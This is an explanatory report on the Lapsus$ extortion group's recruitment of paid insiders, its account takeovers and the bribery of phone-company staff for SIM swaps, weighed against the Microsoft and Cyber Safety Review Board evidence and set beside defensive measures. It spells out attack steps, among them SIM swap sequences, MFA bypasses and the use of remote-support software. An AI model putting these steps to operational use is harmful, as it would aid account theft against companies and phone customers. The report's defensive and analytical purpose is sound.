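# How Lapsus$ recruited paid insiders, and how much its break-ins depended on them

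## Who Lapsus$ were and why an ordinary employee's login was worth buying

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised extortion group, whose members included several teenagers, that attacked dozens of companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. It copied source code and internal documents from firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia, then published them or threatened to. It also advertised for paid insiders, meaning employees or contractors who knowingly give an attacker access, or act for the attacker, in return for money. Criminals had long tricked and bribed the staff of phone companies, but Lapsus$ made its offers openly and to people in many other industries.

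### The group and its short public life

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), Lapsus$ had 8 to 10 known members as of April 2022 and worked mainly from Britain and Brazil. By some accounts, they came from two earlier groups: Cyberteam, a Portuguese-speaking group that defaced Brazilian websites and published politicians' private details, and Recursion Team, which specialised in SIM swapping. In a SIM swap, the attacker moves a victim's phone number to their own SIM card to receive the victim's calls and texted codes. Krebs on Security (2022), the reporter Brian Krebs's news site, described the apparent ringleader as a 17-year-old who had helped found Recursion Team. Its source was Allison Nixon of the security consultancy Unit 221B, who had been tracking individual members since before Lapsus$ existed.

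Some researchers saw people using the name Lapsus$ on forums as early as June 2021. The group became more widely known that December, when it made an extortion demand on Brazil's Ministry of Health, and over the next three months it moved from mostly South American victims to international technology companies. The members announced break-ins, held polls on whom to attack next and posted recruitment advertisements on a public channel on Telegram, a messaging app. The channel had more than 45,000 subscribers by late March 2022. This publicity could work against them, as when they boasted of being inside Microsoft before their download had finished and Microsoft's security team cut the download off.

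Lapsus$ extorted its victims without ransomware, the malware that most extortion gangs of the time used to encrypt a victim's files until the victim paid. Microsoft (2022) described a model of pure extortion and destruction in which the attackers copied sensitive data, often deleted the victim's systems afterwards, and sometimes joined the conference calls where the victim's staff were discussing how to respond. At technology companies, the attackers were usually after source code. An AI developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a comparable target because whoever copies them can run the model.

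The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no evidence of anyone paying Lapsus$ a ransom, but other experts said that some victims had. The group's members did make money by taking over accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and emptying them. The Board found that attackers of this kind sometimes used cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier targets to buy access to new ones.

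On 24 March 2022 news broke that police in London had arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 and released them under investigation. Five days later Lapsus$ announced on Telegram that it was "back from vacation". On 30 March, in the channel's last message that the Board knew of, the group directed followers to another platform. Police charged two teenagers on 1 April. The FBI last saw activity by the group in September 2022 and thought the arrests were probably the reason for the decline.

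That last burst was largely the work of one person. A London jury found in August 2023 that Arion Kurtaj, while on police bail for earlier offences, had hacked the fintech company Revolut, then Uber, then the game maker Rockstar. Insurance Journal (2023) called it a solo spree, whereas The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) reported a finding that unknown members of the group had joined him in the Rockstar theft. A judge sent him to a secure hospital that December. Holt's *GTA 6 hacker pleads guilty to stealing and leaking gameplay footage* (2026) noted that he was fit to stand trial by 2026. Hindustan Times' *Arion Kurtaj, GTA 6 hacker, pleads guilty to cyberattacks on Rockstar Games* (2026) reported that he pleaded guilty in November 2026 to hacking the same three companies and the phone company BT/EE. The court set sentencing for 23 November.

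The name has outlived the group. *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (Krebs, 2025) described a gang thought to combine people from Lapsus$ and two other groups. In July 2026, *Группировка Lapsus$* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reported that Lapsus$ had announced its own dissolution, and treated everything done under the name over five years as the work of one organisation. Two months later, *Brief hijack makes Elsevier domains redirect to LAPSUS$ "Chapter II" page* (Zorz, 2026) reported that visitors to three of the publisher Elsevier's web domains had landed on a page headed "LAPSUS$ GROUP, Chapter II". It is unclear how many of the original members took part in any of this, and evidence about the later gangs is a poor guide to the methods used in 2021 and 2022.

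### What one login opened

Employees who work from home commonly connect to their company's systems through a VPN or Citrix. A VPN is an encrypted connection into the company network, and Citrix shows a company desktop on the user's own screen. Either gives a remote worker much of the access they would have at a desk in the building. The company recognises that worker mainly by what they type or tap when they log in.

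Initial access is the first foothold an attacker gains in an organisation's systems, and Lapsus$ typically got it by taking over somebody's account. Researchers who spoke to the Board did not see Lapsus$ or the related groups use any software flaw that was not already public, and the groups got in through known flaws in only a limited number of cases. The attacker therefore usually needed one employee's password and a way past any other login checks the company used.

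Lapsus$ bought stolen logins on criminal forums. It also used Redline, an infostealer, which is malware that copies saved passwords and session cookies from an infected computer. Some of the attackers the Board studied used an initial access broker, a criminal who obtains logins or footholds and sells them to other criminals. Some of what was for sale was more useful than a password, because someone who copies a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in, can often skip both the password and the check that follows.

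That check is multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof besides the password, such as a texted code, a phone prompt or a hardware key. The kinds differ a good deal in strength:

- A code sent by text or voice call is the weakest, because a SIM swap delivers it to the attacker.
- A phone app that asks only for a tap on "approve" does not depend on the phone number, but it is open to MFA fatigue, which means sending a user repeated login prompts until the user approves one.
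- An app that makes the user type in a number is harder to approve by accident. A fake login page can still collect what the user types.
- Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a FIDO2 key, closes that gap, because its proof cannot be read out, forwarded or used on a fake site.

An attacker can also get around the check through help-desk deception, which means posing as a colleague to persuade support staff to reset a login. A paid insider makes most of this effort unnecessary, because the employee willingly hands over the password and approves the prompt.

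According to Microsoft, once the attackers had a working login, they typically connected their own computer to the company's VPN. Sometimes they also registered it in the company's directory of accounts and devices, so that systems restricted to known machines would accept it. They used AD Explorer, a freely available tool, to list every user and group on the network and see which accounts were likely to have greater privileges. Then they looked for the passwords to those accounts in internal wikis, ticketing systems, code repositories and chat, where office staff write things down.

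The attackers found administrative passwords in a spreadsheet, cloud access keys left in Slack, and privileged credentials written into a script on a misconfigured shared drive, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. They also gained higher access by exploiting unpatched flaws in internal servers, which a company may be slower to fix because outsiders are not supposed to reach those servers, or by phoning the help desk and asking it to reset a more powerful account. One security company estimated for the Board that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$ compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many corporate networks.

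The person who sold a login did not need to be important. A support agent with no right to see source code could still have an account that connected to the network and opened the company wiki, and the attackers could look for further access themselves. Using such a login also attracts less attention than a technical attack. Microsoft noted that because the credentials were legitimate, some of the intruders' activity might look like normal work.

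Some of the group's attacks failed. The Board found that organisations with several layers of defence, including stronger MFA and quick detection of odd account activity, repelled such attackers or recovered fast. The value of an ordinary login depended on how much it gave access to, and on whether anyone noticed when an intruder used it to search widely.

### Why phone companies and outsourcers mattered

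Some employees' access reaches well beyond their own employer. A phone company controls which SIM card a number is assigned to, which largely determines who can log in to accounts that send login codes by text. Lapsus$ hijacked the accounts of phone-company employees and contractors, then used the company's own customer-management tools to reassign victims' numbers. One corrupt or careless worker at a carrier could therefore expose accounts at many other companies.

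An outsourcer, often called a BPO (for business process outsourcing), is a firm that runs call centers, support or other processes for client companies and often has logins to their systems. An attacker who breaks into one may be able to reach several clients. In January 2022, one of the attackers the Board studied used an outsourced support contractor's computer to reach a service provider's internal tools, but the real target was the provider's customers. Outsourced help desks were also attractive because, as Microsoft observed, some companies let them raise an account's privileges, so an attacker who persuades an agent there may get more than a password reset.

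Some of the organisations that spoke to the Cyber Safety Review Board had left their outsourcers out of their risk planning, although the outsourcers had sensitive access. Many had different processes for onboarding outsourced workers and managing the risk they posed than for their own staff, and most of the contracts did not make clear who was responsible for preventing or responding to a break-in. Lapsus$ showed that many employers were not used to this kind of attack, although Nixon told Krebs on Security that phone companies had grown used to it.

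### Where the evidence comes from

Most public information about the group's methods comes from two documents, and neither shows how often a paid insider was involved.

Microsoft published its analysis on 22 March 2022 and updated it two days later. The analysis draws on the company's own investigations of several intrusions, some of which it helped customers stop. But Microsoft wrote it while the latest attacks were still being investigated, and was itself a victim, acknowledging in the same text that the group had compromised one of its accounts. Microsoft says it "found instances" in which the group got in through recruited employees of the target or of its suppliers and business partners, but does not say how many.

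The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts that reviewed major incidents. Its July 2023 report on Lapsus$ drew on nearly 40 organisations and individuals and about 130 published sources. The Board could not compel testimony. It approached 12 organisations that Lapsus$ had targeted; six took part, four declined and two never answered. A company that had found a bribed employee would have had some reason not to take part, though nothing in the report indicates that any stayed away for that reason.

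The Board examined Lapsus$ together with neighbouring groups, calling them all "threat actors", because their members and methods overlapped so much. It did not try to attribute any attack conclusively to Lapsus$. It states that some of the threat actors paid employees and contractors, who then handed over credentials, approved MFA requests or carried out actions themselves. In the same paragraph, it names Lapsus$ only when describing the advertising and the sums offered. Read strictly, the passage shows that someone in these groups bribed staff successfully and that Lapsus$ tried to.

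Nor are the two documents independent of each other. Microsoft was one of the organisations that briefed the Board, and the Board cites Microsoft's analysis again and again. MITRE's *LAPSUS$* (2022), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, looks like a third witness, but its line on recruited employees closely follows Microsoft's wording. (The entry is useful for the group's other names, DEV-0537 and Strawberry Tempest, both of which are Microsoft's labels.)

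The 28 expert organisations that the Board lists by name also include none from Latin America or Portugal. The security firm Flashpoint, which Krebs on Security cited in March 2022, placed 15 of the group's victims, most of the total, in those places.

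## What the advertisements offered and what a paid employee did

Members of Lapsus$ advertised for insiders in at least two places, on Reddit in 2021 and on the group's own Telegram channel in March 2022. On Reddit, they offered employees of three American mobile carriers a weekly payment. On Telegram, the group asked employees in several industries for access to their employers' networks but did not name a price.

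### The Reddit posts

Krebs on Security published a screenshot of one of the Reddit posts. In it, a core Lapsus$ member who called himself Oklaqq and WhiteDoxbin offered employees of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week to do "inside jobs". Krebs's sources said the group had been recruiting on several social media platforms since at least November 2021.

It is not obvious what WhiteDoxbin meant by an inside job. The Cyber Safety Review Board, citing the Krebs article and an unnamed security company, wrote that the money was for SIM swaps. That is plausible, since he had a background in SIM swapping. It would also explain the weekly rate, because a carrier employee can keep doing swaps until somebody notices, whereas providing a login is more like a single sale.

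The advertised $20,000 a week was a maximum, and a high one. The Board heard of shop employees who performed SIM swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. If that was the price of one swap, an employee would have had to do 20 to 40 a week to earn $20,000. WhiteDoxbin may have expected that many, or he may have picked a number that would get attention. Neither Krebs nor the Board reports that anyone earned that much.

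T-Mobile, one of the three carriers, did suffer a break-in. *Leaked Chats Show LAPSUS$ Stole T-Mobile Source Code* (Krebs on Security, 2022) reported that a member called White told his teammates he had got into T-Mobile's Slack and Bitbucket accounts. About 12 hours later, he showed them that his script had downloaded more than 30,000 source code repositories. T-Mobile said its monitoring tools had detected someone using stolen credentials. A company could also describe a login sold by an employee as stolen, so the statement doesn't establish whether the break-in was connected to the Reddit offer.

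### The Telegram notice of 10 March 2022

Lapsus$ posted its best-known advertisement shortly after leaking data from Nvidia and Samsung. The security company Forescout reproduced the full text in *The rise, fall and return of a hacking group* (2022). ReliaQuest's analysts saw the message on 10 March, according to the company's *Meet Lapsus$*, and Paganini (2022) reported it the next day in *Lapsus$ Ransomware Group is hiring, it announced recruitment of insiders*.

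The group wanted people at four kinds of company, and gave examples of each:

- Telecoms companies, such as Claro, Telefónica and AT&T. Their staff could carry out SIM swaps.
- Large software and gaming companies, such as Microsoft, Apple, EA and IBM. These had the source code that the group liked to publish or threaten to publish.
- Call centers and "BPM" firms (business process management, much the same trade as a BPO), such as Atento and Teleperformance. Their agents often work inside the systems of client companies.
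- Server hosts, such as OVH and Locaweb. Lapsus$ did not explain this choice, but a host runs machines and websites for many customers, so the attraction was probably similar to that of an outsourcer.

Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, had helped several of the group's victims. It thought that Lapsus$ had probably broken into some companies only to reach their customers, or to get past MFA somewhere else. That fits the choice of phone companies, call centers and hosts. (A successor gang sought insiders at nearly the same kinds of employer in October 2025, as Unit 42 later reported.)

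Two of the companies in the notice were already victims. Lapsus$ had announced a break-in at Claro in December 2021, and Forescout attributes the June 2021 theft of EA's source code to the group because of a member's links to the theft. The group may have wanted a way back into companies that had since shut it out. Lapsus$ then claimed a break-in at Microsoft on 20 March, and Motherboard, a technology news site, pointed out that the group had been looking for Microsoft insiders earlier that month. The timing suggests that an insider may have helped, but Microsoft said only that the attackers had compromised a single account and did not explain how.

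The group asked employees to provide "A VPN OR CITRIX TO THE NETWORK, or some anydesk", and said in capital letters that it was not looking for data. AnyDesk is remote-support software that lets someone see and control a computer from another location. Asking only for access made it easier to qualify, because the attackers would do the searching themselves. An applicant did not need to know where the source code was, have permission to open it, or copy any files, the step that most obviously looks like theft.

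Lapsus$ also invited people who did not work at these companies but had access to them through a VPN or virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI), such as Citrix. These could include contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees whose accounts still worked, and criminals selling stolen passwords. A login the group obtained through this advertisement therefore did not necessarily come from a paid insider.

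The group wrote "You will be paid if you would like" and invited people to get in touch to discuss payment. ReliaQuest noted that the group gave no amount or currency. The wording suggests that Lapsus$ expected some people to help for free, perhaps fans of the channel or people with a grudge against their employer.

Many of the group's recruitment advertisements were in both English and Portuguese, according to Krebs on Security, which suited a list that included American companies and others with many Brazilian employees. Forescout counted over 50,000 members across two of the group's Telegram chats. Many of them must have been fans, reporters and security researchers, but the notice was free to post and one reply from the right person would have been enough.

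### Whether this was a new method

If Krebs's sources are right, Lapsus$ had been recruiting insiders for at least four months by the time of the March notice. The security company Rapid7 described the notice at the time as a departure from the group's earlier attacks, which it said had relied on phishing, but most of the evidence is against this.

The earlier attacks had also used methods other than phishing. The hackers who stole EA's source code in 2021 said they had bought login cookies for an EA Slack channel from a criminal marketplace, then tricked an IT support worker into letting them into the company's network. ReliaQuest, also writing that March, thought the group probably used a mixture of methods, and mentioned exposed remote-desktop services, phishing emails and access brokers. Outsiders also knew little about the early attacks. NCC Group, a security firm, had first come across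 Lapsus$ during an incident-response job months before the group's public debut in December 2021.

Rapid7 had a point about the advertising. The Reddit offer that Krebs published came from one member and was aimed at phone-company staff, whom SIM swappers had been bribing for years. He may have written it for his own swapping business rather than for Lapsus$. But in March the group asked in its own name for access to corporate networks, in industries where most employees had probably never seen such an offer.

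Other criminals had tried to bribe insiders before Lapsus$ did. Christian Lees of the security company Resecurity told Paganini that criminal and state-backed groups had made similar offers covertly, through LinkedIn or employees' personal email. Platsis (2023), in an article for IBM, called the recruiting one of Lapsus$'s more novel techniques but said it had precedents.

Two earlier offers to insiders are well known. In August 2020 US prosecutors charged Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian man who they said had offered an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee reported the approach, and the FBI arrested Kriuchkov. In 2021 the ransomware gang LockBit displayed notices on the screens of computers it had encrypted, offering millions of dollars for company logins.

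The Tesla offer was private and specific, but the recruiter had to meet his target in person, which led to his arrest. LockBit's notices were less risky for the gang, but the people most likely to see them were the staff of a company it had already attacked and the consultants helping them. Lapsus$ advertised to tens of thousands of people and named the employers it wanted, without anyone having to leave home, but those companies could read the advertisement too and warn their staff.

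### How the sale worked

Interested employees had to message a separate Telegram account to discuss terms. Neither Microsoft nor the Board describes how the group checked that an employee's access worked or when it paid. Paganini wrote that payment followed once the insider had granted access, but he was describing the offer rather than an observed sale.

According to Microsoft, the employee had to give the attackers access in one of two ways. One was to hand over a username and password, then approve the MFA prompt when the attacker logged in. The other was to install AnyDesk or a similar program on a work computer, so that the attacker could take control of a machine that was already logged in. According to the Board, some recruits carried out tasks themselves, so the attackers did not need a login.

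An employee who handed over a login might have to approve more than one MFA prompt. If an employer makes people log in again every day, the attacker needs the employee's help every day. Some of the organisations that spoke to the Board shortened their login sessions after an attack, which would reduce how long a single bribed approval gives an attacker access. The attackers could get round this by registering their own device for MFA while they were inside, then approving the prompts themselves.

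### Which defences a willing employee defeats

Companies design most login security on the assumption that employees want to keep intruders out. When an employee sells access, how much of that security still works depends on the kind of access sold.

| Defence | Employee hands over a login | Employee lets the attacker control a work computer |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Fails | Fails |
| Texted code, or a tap on "approve" | Fails | Fails |
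| Typing in a number to approve a login | Fails | Fails |
| FIDO2 key | Holds, unless the employee gives up the key or enrols another | Fails, because the employee has already logged in |
| Only company-managed computers may connect | Holds, if the attacker cannot enrol a computer | Fails, because the computer is company-managed |
| Ban on installing remote-support software | Makes no difference | Holds, if the employee cannot get round it |
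| Narrow permissions for each account | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Most kinds of MFA fail when the employee hands over a login, because the employee can also read out a texted code, tap "approve", or type in the number that the attacker sees on the login screen. Microsoft recommended this last method, number matching, as one of the stronger options against Lapsus$, but it does not stop an employee who is cooperating with the attacker. One organisation told the Board that it had given employees a way to flag false login requests, but such reporting does not help when the employee has sold the login and is expecting the request.

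FIDO2 keys are a better defence because the employee has no code to pass on, and the attacker would need the key itself. The Board found hardware-backed FIDO2 the most resilient kind of MFA, though it was judging all kinds of attacks, not just bribery. A determined employee could still give the key away, but might then be unable to log in to do their own job. They could also enrol a second key for the attacker, though the employer can restrict enrolment.

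A rule that only company-managed computers may connect should also stop an outsider who has a password and an approved login prompt. In a Telegram message that Forescout reproduced, Lapsus$ said that Nvidia had such a rule, and that its VPN accepted only computers enrolled in the company's device-management system. The attackers had apparently enrolled a virtual machine of their own. Lapsus$ said that Nvidia then used the enrolment to reach that machine and encrypt its data, but that the group had a backup. If this is true, the rule did not keep the attackers out, though it gave Nvidia some access to their equipment.

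The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well a company controls enrolment. Microsoft had seen the group register computers in victims' directories, and it advised companies to block device enrolment and MFA registration when a login looks risky. It also reported that strict access conditions on VPNs had worked against the group's methods.

Remote-support software bypasses both FIDO2 keys and the managed-computer rule. The employee logs in with their own key, on a company computer at their usual place of work, and the attacker then takes over. To prevent this, the employer has to control what runs on the computer. One organisation told the Board that after its attack it had blocked third-party remote-support software and required all access to internal systems to come from company-managed machines. Employers need both measures, because with only the managed-computer rule, a bribed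 employee can still easily let an attacker in through remote-support software.

Both are hard to apply where people use their own computers for work, because the employer has less control over what they install. The Board found that attackers had moved from employees' personal devices into company networks. One victim responded by banning personal devices in the riskier parts of its business.

Restrictions on logins and software don't stop an employee who carries out the task in person, so the employer has to rely on limiting what one person can do alone. The Board recommended that companies ask for a fresh login with phishing-resistant MFA before each sensitive action, such as opening a sensitive customer record or taking on administrator rights. A bribed employee can pass this check but has to take part in person every time, and the log ties each action to that employee's key. An attacker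 using remote-support software would also need the employee at the desk for every important step.

Limiting employees' permissions helps whichever kind of access they sell. Unit 42 observed that an attacker with purchased credentials has the same privileges as the employee. Commenting on the March notice, Rapid7 said that, whether or not the recruiting worked, employees should have only the access rights they need. These limits help less if the attacker can find passwords for more privileged accounts in the company's wiki, as Lapsus$ often did.

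### What a paid insider leaves behind

When an attacker uses a login that an employee handed over, the sign-in is recorded as coming from an unfamiliar computer or network, and sometimes a newly registered device. Microsoft published searches that companies could run for sign-ins from rented servers and commercial VPN services, and for accounts that appeared in two countries within about ten minutes. Lapsus$ knew about this kind of country check and picked VPN exit points near its targets. A bribed employee who keeps working may still give the attacker away, because the account is then active on two computers at once.

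Remote-support software leaves a record of its installation on the work computer and of its connections to an outside service. The sign-in records look normal, so a company that watches only those could miss the software. An employee who acts in person leaves ordinary log entries under their own name. These entries are easy to trace once someone is suspicious, but there may be little to raise suspicion.

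The attacker's next steps are often easier to notice than the login. One built-in alert that Microsoft pointed to detects an account searching repeatedly for sensitive material on a company's internal sites, which a support agent would rarely have reason to do. Microsoft advised defending against Lapsus$ with methods like those of an insider-risk program, but with the short response times that an outside attack requires.

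None of these records shows that an employee was paid. Someone who was paid to approve a login can say it was a mistake, and someone who was paid to install AnyDesk can say the help desk asked them to. Both stories would be believable, because the Board found that attackers did trick employees into approving prompts and downloading remote-management tools.

MFA fatigue tends to leave a string of ignored or refused prompts before the approval, whereas an employee who has agreed to help the attackers would probably approve the first one. But a tired or careless employee might do that too. Proving bribery would usually require the employee's private messages or financial records, which an employer generally cannot get, so a company that reports "compromised credentials" may not know whether an employee sold them.

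### Whether the group could pay

Recruited employees did give the group access, so it is reasonable to infer that some were paid. But neither Microsoft nor the Board names an employee who took money from Lapsus$ or gives a sum that the group actually paid. Lees told Paganini that Resecurity's investigation showed the group was successful, but did not say whether bribery contributed to that success.

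The lack of documented payments is only weak evidence that Lapsus$ paid no insiders. DarkOwl's *Darknet Threat Actor Report* traced a post in which the group gave an address for payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. If Lapsus$ also paid its insiders in Monero, outsiders would find little trace of the payments.

Ransoms are a doubtful source of funds, because the FBI and other experts disagree about whether anyone paid. The accounts can be reconciled if some victims paid without telling the police, which the FBI told the Board was possible. A security firm working for such a victim might well know. The FBI also did not know of Lapsus$ selling stolen data. Even if some victims paid, the total was probably small. According to ISACA's *Who is Lapsus$?*, most analysts think the group never collected many ransoms.

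The demands that became public mostly look like failures. Lapsus$ leaked EA's data in August 2021 after failing to get $28 million for it, according to DarkOwl. That summer it also demanded $4 million from the British phone company EE, in text messages sent to EE's customers. The group wanted Nvidia to remove a limit on using its graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. When that failed, it offered to sell a way round the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds, and the Board could not tell whether it made any money. Unit 42 found that in most cases Lapsus$ did not attempt extortion, and thought the group cared more about notoriety.

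The money to pay insiders more likely came from the group's thefts from cryptocurrency accounts, the earliest Lapsus$ attacks that Microsoft observed. Attackers who could use stolen cryptocurrency to buy access from a broker could have paid an employee the same way.

WhiteDoxbin may also have had money of his own. In October 2020, under the name Breachbase, he wrote on a criminal forum that he had $100,000 in bitcoin to spend on undisclosed flaws in products such as GitHub and Cisco's VPN. That would have paid one carrier employee for five weeks at the top rate in the Reddit post. Krebs on Security also quoted his entry on Doxbin, a site where people publish others' private details. The entry put his fortune at more than 300 bitcoin, or close to $14 million, enough for about 700 weeks at that rate. But people who hated him wrote it. He had bought Doxbin, run it badly, sold it back at a loss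 and leaked its data. The forum post is also weak evidence, because a buyer who wants sellers to get in touch has reason to exaggerate.

Lapsus$ could probably afford to buy an occasional login, but it is much less clear that it could have paid several people $20,000 a week. It could advertise that figure without having the money, and an employee who handed over access and never got paid could hardly complain to anyone.

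## SIM swapping and the bribery of phone-company staff

Lapsus$ wanted to recruit phone-company staff mainly for SIM swaps. Carriers move numbers to new SIM cards when customers change phones, and a fraudulent swap uses the same process. If the victim works at a company the attacker wants to break into, the swap can help the attacker log in to that company's systems.

### From a phone number to a company login

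A fraudulent swap aimed at a company generally works like this:

1. The attacker picks an employee and learns their name, phone number and some of what the carrier has on file about them.
2. Someone with access to the carrier's customer-management tool moves the number to a SIM card that the attacker holds. The employee's own phone stops receiving calls and texts.
3. The attacker enters the employee's password, or asks to reset it, and the code or reset link goes to the attacker's phone.
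4. Once logged in, the attacker can register their own device for MFA, and no longer needs the number.

Port-out fraud has the same result, but moves the number to an account at another carrier.

Lapsus$ used the hijacked accounts of carrier staff and fake emergency data requests to learn victims' details, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. US law lets service providers release customer data to officials immediately when someone's life may be in danger, and attackers exploited this by posing as police. The Board heard that researchers were tracking at least 112 domains that attackers had used to send such requests. In April 2021 a teenager called Everlynn advertised fake requests on a criminal forum for $100 to $250 each. Krebs on Security concluded that Everlynn was apparently the same person as Amtrak, later a member of Lapsus$.

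A SIM swap is not always enough to get into a company. If the company asks for a password and then texts a code, the attacker still has to steal or buy the password. The phone number may be enough if the company lets people reset a forgotten password by text. Attackers can also use a swap to get into an employee's personal email, so a company can be at risk from a personal phone contract it doesn't know about. Krebs on Security quoted Microsoft as saying that the group sometimes broke into personal accounts first, because people often use them to recover work passwords.

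The Board found that attackers gained initial access through SIM swaps "in several instances", but did not say how many of these Lapsus$ carried out.

### Three ways to get the number moved

The attacker can deceive a carrier employee by visiting a shop or phoning customer support and pretending to be a customer with a new phone. Carriers find this hard to prevent because some real customers cannot prove who they are. The Board mentioned people who had lost their identity cards, were traveling abroad or were escaping domestic abuse.

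The attacker can also take over a carrier employee's account and move the number without the employee knowing. This is the only method the Board describes Lapsus$ using. Other criminals have put malware on shop computers, or stolen tablets that shop staff use to manage customers' accounts.

The attacker can also pay a phone-company employee, whom criminals call an "innie". The Board's figure of $500 to $1,000 for a swap appears in a footnote and comes from a single security researcher. The researcher said criminals had paid shop staff "as little as" that, so other employees may have earned more. The Board does not connect these payments to Lapsus$. Its broader finding that attackers can bribe phone-company staff has more support, from interviews with targeted organizations and from attackers' own public comments.

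The Board noted that shop jobs tend to be badly paid, employers do little vetting, some staff are minors, and people can move between companies without anyone keeping track. An employee with few prospects at the company may think they have little to lose. If Everlynn's service worked as advertised, an attacker could have bought a victim's details and a SIM swap for between $600 and $1,250.

Carrier staff have continued to sell access. In September 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced Kenneth Carter, who had worked at an AT&T store in Portland, Oregon, to 16 months in prison. He had sold access to AT&T's network to criminals who then used customers' personal information to carry out SIM swaps, according to *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000* (McNamara, 2026). *Fired AT&T Employee's Fraud Scheme Ends in Federal Prison* (McClallen, 2026) describes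 the buyer as a single hacker. In both accounts Carter sold his access, much as the Lapsus$ notice of March 2022 had asked employees to do.

### How to count a bribed swap

Carter's crime was both a SIM swap and the purchase of access from an insider. The two categories overlap, so a tally that puts each break-in in only one category will be misleading.

Suppose an attacker pays a worker in a phone carrier's shop to move the number of an engineer at a software company, logs in as the engineer with a texted code, and copies the company's source code. The software company's investigators will find a SIM swap but may never learn why the carrier moved the number, so their report could be accurate without mentioning a bribe. Only the carrier would report the bribe, and only if it investigated and found the corrupt employee.

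It also matters whose employee took the money. Nobody at the software company took a bribe, and the shop worker's employer may have no business relationship with it. Microsoft refers to recruited employees of the target, its suppliers or its business partners. That would include the shop worker if the target was the carrier, but probably not if it was the software company. The Cyber Safety Review Board discusses SIM swaps under the theft of MFA codes, and mentions them again under insider recruitment because of the Reddit offer.

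A fair comparison needs separate records of how the attacker got past the login, whether an employee was paid, and which company employed that person. A SIM swap obtained through bribery then counts under both SIM swapping and paid insiders, so the two totals can add up to more than the number of break-ins.

Buying a login from a criminal marketplace should not count as paying an insider, because the seller is usually another criminal and the employee may not know the login is for sale. This distinction matters for T-Mobile, the phone company where the group's methods are best documented.

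### The T-Mobile intrusion

The evidence comes from a week of private Telegram messages among the group's seven core members, sent shortly before the arrests of March 2022. Krebs on Security got them from the owner of Doxbin, the site whose data the group's leader, White, had leaked. The owner had a motive to embarrass White, but screenshots support parts of the story, and T-Mobile confirmed that an intruder had used stolen credentials.

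Lapsus$ broke into T-Mobile several times that month. Its members kept targeting T-Mobile employees because the company's internal tools would let them do SIM swaps themselves. White once shared his screen with Amtrak while they explored T-Mobile's systems. Amtrak asked him to hide the company's logo, since Amtrak's parents knew about the SIM swapping and might have realized what was going on.

By 19 March the group had access to Atlas, a T-Mobile tool for managing customer accounts. White used it to look up accounts associated with the FBI and the Defense Department, and found that changing them required extra verification. The others wanted to take money from wealthy people, and pleaded with him not to risk their access by trying to swap government numbers. Amtrak protested, "I worked really hard for this!" after White called the Atlas access trash and cut the VPN connection.

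The Board treats this as a failed attempt to take over the phones of government personnel, and attributes the failure to extra protections on the accounts. Its evidence, according to a footnote, is the Krebs article. That article describes White searching for the accounts and then arguing with his teammates, so he may never have requested a swap. The protections probably helped, but White also gave up the access himself.

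White preferred to steal source code, and soon downloaded the 30,000 repositories. The group stored them on a rented Amazon server. The FBI then seized the server, and Amtrak had made no backup. The members got back into T-Mobile to download the code again, but the company's systems revoked their access token. White thought the repeated downloads were the reason: "Cloning 30k repos four times in 24 hours isn't very normal."

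T-Mobile said the systems the intruder accessed contained no customer or government information. This is hard to reconcile with the screenshots of Atlas, unless the company meant only the systems that held its source code. Krebs does not report that the group used its Atlas access to complete any SIM swaps.

The T-Mobile logins seem to have come from criminal markets rather than from paid employees. Whenever the group lost access to one employee's account, it found or bought another set of VPN credentials. Members often shopped at Russian Market, a site that sells access to hacked computers and the passwords saved on them. ITPro's *LAPSUS$ breached T-Mobile systems, stole source code* states more firmly that the group bought the T-Mobile logins, some on Russian Market, but its source is the same Krebs article.

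According to Krebs, the group lost access when the real employee tried to log in or changed their password. This is also evidence against bribery, because a paid employee would have had a reason to avoid disrupting the attackers, or at least to warn them.

Lapsus$ may have broken into T-Mobile partly by deception. Krebs writes that at most of its targets, the group had to trick staff into adding one of its devices to the list allowed to use the VPN, but he does not say that this happened at T-Mobile.

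A paid insider may still have been involved. The messages cover only one week, and White could have dealt with an employee privately. The Board notes that some initial access brokers recruit insiders themselves, so an attacker could buy a login without knowing it came from an insider. But there is no evidence that either happened at T-Mobile. White had publicly offered money to T-Mobile employees and called himself "Lapsus Jobs" in these chats, yet for this break-in his group apparently bought or found stolen passwords.

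### Which safeguards would stop a paid employee

Many of the changes the Cyber Safety Review Board proposed for phone companies are meant to help honest employees recognize impostors. For example, carriers could require two government identity documents, check them over video, or photograph the person asking for the swap. A bribed employee could get around most of these checks by recording that the customer had passed them.

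An account lock is more promising. The Board wanted customers to be able to block SIM swaps on their accounts at every level of the carrier's systems, including the tools that support staff and outsourcers use. The lock would work against deception, stolen accounts and bribery, as long as no single employee could remove it. The extra verification that White encountered on government accounts offered similar protection.

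The Board suggested a waiting period of up to 24 hours, during which the carrier would notify the account holder, giving them time to object. But it proposed this for people who lack sufficient identification, so a corrupt employee could avoid the delay by claiming to have seen a passport. Delaying every swap would prevent this, but honest customers with new phones would have to wait for service.

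The Board also wanted employees to approve each swap with a hardware key or a biometric check. This could have seriously hindered Lapsus$ at T-Mobile, where the group was using employees' logins remotely, but a paid employee could still use the key to approve a swap.

Tracking fraudulent swaps by dealer targets bribery more directly. The Board recommended that carriers do this every month and stop doing business with dealers that fail to act. This would give shop owners a financial reason to supervise their staff. The monthly counts should soon expose a shop with one busy "innie", but probably not an employee who did a single swap and then quit.

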